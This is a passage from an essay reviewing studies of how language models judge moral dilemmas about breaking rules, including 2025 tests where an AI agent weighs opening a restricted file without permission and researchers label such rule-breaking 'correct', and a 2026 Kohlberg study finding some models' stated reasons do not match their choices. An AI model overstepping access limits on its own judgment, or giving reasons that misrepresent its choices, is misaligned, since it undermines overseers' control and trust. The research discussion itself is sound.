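Three years later, *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) tested four more capable models on 240 stories in which an AI agent considers breaking a rule. The models were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one story, the agent is a research assistant that could secure a $1 million grant by opening a collaborator's file in a restricted folder without permission. In the 120 "hard" stories, breaking the rule does little harm and benefits everyone involved. In the 120 "easy" stories, it does more harm and brings a small benefit to the rule-breaker alone.

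Each model answered "yes" or "no" under four kinds of instruction:

- **Minimal:** it simply gave an answer, and did reasonably well but noticeably worse on the hard stories.
- **Rules:** it applied the most obvious rule, which worked on the easy stories and often failed on the hard ones.
- **Bargaining:** it imagined what everyone affected would agree to. This gave nearly perfect scores but needed the most computation.
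- **Choosing a method:** it applied a rule if the case was ordinary or the stakes were low, and otherwise imagined a bargain. Both its accuracy and its use of computation fell between those of the previous two methods.

An answer counts as correct here if it matches the researchers' own labels, and they labelled every hard story "break the rule". Such labels can be far from popular opinion. In one of the earlier stories they used to develop the instructions, Hank would get $1 million for replacing a single flower in his neighbour's bed with a plastic one, and the "correct" answer is that he may. A model that gives this answer would disagree with the more than 40 per cent of people in the 2024 experiments who refused even the slightest damage for the largest sum.

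The bargaining instruction also told the models to treat the imagined agreement as the moral answer and to ignore earlier assumptions about rights, so the high scores show that the models can apply a contractualist method, but not that they would choose it. Results under the minimal instruction are better evidence of the models' own leanings. Every mistake on a hard story is a refusal to break the rule, so the models still tended to be stricter than the researchers wanted.

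#### A bargain over the office door

Levine and colleagues offer a formula for the ideal agreement. It multiplies together what each person gains compared with no agreement, and the best arrangement is the one with the largest product. For the office door, with one visitor and one landlord, the value of breaking in would be

visitor's gain × landlord's gain

If the robot's operator pays the landlord exactly what the door was worth to him, his gain is zero. The product is then zero however much the visitor gains, so saving the visitor scores no higher than leaving him on the floor. Breaking the door scores higher only if the landlord is paid more than it was worth to him, say $2,500 for a $2,000 door, or if he cares whether the visitor lives.

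This result is odd for an emergency, where *Ploof* and *Vincent* together let a dock owner recover only the cost of the damage. The problem doesn't arise in Hank's story, because the stranger's money can make both neighbours richer. Levine and colleagues accept that other standards could replace their formula, including Scanlon's test, under which full compensation would probably be enough.

Two of their other assumptions fit Hank's case better than a robot's. The models had to assume their answer would set no precedent, but a rule in a robot's software applies to every door the fleet reaches. The method also reserves its slowest reasoning for unusual, high-stakes cases, including emergencies where someone could die during a half-minute delay. The framework allows an engineer to have the robot work through such bargains in advance and store the results as rules.

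### Heinz put to the machines

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) applied Kohlberg's scale to 13 AI models. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, all date from 2025 or earlier. Each answered six dilemmas, including Heinz's and one about stolen food, under three kinds of instruction: to reply directly, to reason step by step, and to respond as a moral philosopher. Another language model then assigned a Kohlberg stage to each of more than 600 answers.

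| Stage | Models' answers | Estimate for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1% | about 15% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

The average stage was 5.54 for the Heinz dilemma and 5.28 for the stolen food dilemma, which scored lowest of the six. The type of instruction made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this pattern "moral ventriloquism", meaning that the models have learned to sound like mature moral thinkers without developing as people do.

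The comparison with people is weak because Kasat and colleagues base their human figures partly on the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare and did not sort their reasons into Kohlberg's stages. The high scores for models are more believable, but their meaning is uncertain. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), which asked models to place their own reasoning on the scale, points out that models do not develop through childhood as people do. It suggests that scores at stages 5 and 6 may reflect only fluency in the language of rights and social contracts.

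The stages also don't show how often the models would let Heinz steal. A robot that always reasoned at stage 6 could decide to protect the druggist's property or to save the wife's life, and an engineer would need to know which.

#### Reasons that do not match the choice

Kasat and colleagues also compared each model's reasons with the action it chose. The two mostly matched, but some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave reasons from stages 5 and 6 for choices that the researchers thought more typical of stages 3 and 4.

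A mismatch between its reasons and its choices would be a serious fault in a robot that has to explain a broken door to its owner. The evidence for such a mismatch is weak, though, because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, and people at any stage can choose either action. A researcher who calls a choice "stage 4" first has to decide what a person at stage 5 ought to choose. A clearer test would use two cases that differ in one respect, such as whether the pharmacy is open. If a model says that Heinz may steal only as a last resort and then lets him steal from a shop that would have given him credit, its choice conflicts with its reasons.

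### From a stated answer to a broken door

No robot chooses between property and a life in any of these experiments. Even in the tests that use stories about AI agents, the model only gives a one-word answer and takes no action. Its answer might not match what it would do if it controlled the robot. It might answer "yes" but keep phoning the landlord, or answer "no" but push if its main instruction were to keep people safe. Researchers could test this in a simulated building where the model controls the robot's horn, phone and motors.

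The stories also supply facts that a robot would have to find out. Hank knows that the stranger will kill his son, and Heinz knows that his wife is dying. A model could judge every such story as most people do and still mistake a sleeping cleaner for a dying visitor. The participants also didn't have to say how likely a death must be before Hank may touch the mural, so their answers don't show whether a robot may break 1,000 car windows to save one child.

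Models may also have been trained on these cases. Textbooks have discussed the Heinz dilemma for decades, so a model can repeat a familiar answer without reasoning through the case. Jin and colleagues chose unusual cases that were unlikely to be in any model's training data in 2022, but then published them online. The 2025 stories are newer, but Gemini 2.5 Flash helped write them and was then one of the four models tested on them.

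Small wording changes can matter as much as the choice of model. Jin and colleagues worded each question in four ways, and GPT-3's score on the property cases varied by about six points around its average, while its lead over a program that always says "no" was only two points. A manufacturer that tested its robot's software with one wording of a question would learn little about how the software responds to a frightened bystander who words it differently.

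A majority can also be wrong, so Ripstein would not have to give up his view of the cabin because 52 out of 60 American internet users would let Hank paint over a mural. Surveys are more relevant to the argument from what owners would accept, since owners know what they would accept. But even the 100 participants who put a price on damage to their own homes imagined a stranger paying to do the damage on a whim. To learn whether an operator may presume consent, researchers would have to ask landlords whether they would let a robot break their door for someone who might be dying, and how often the robot could be wrong before they changed their minds.
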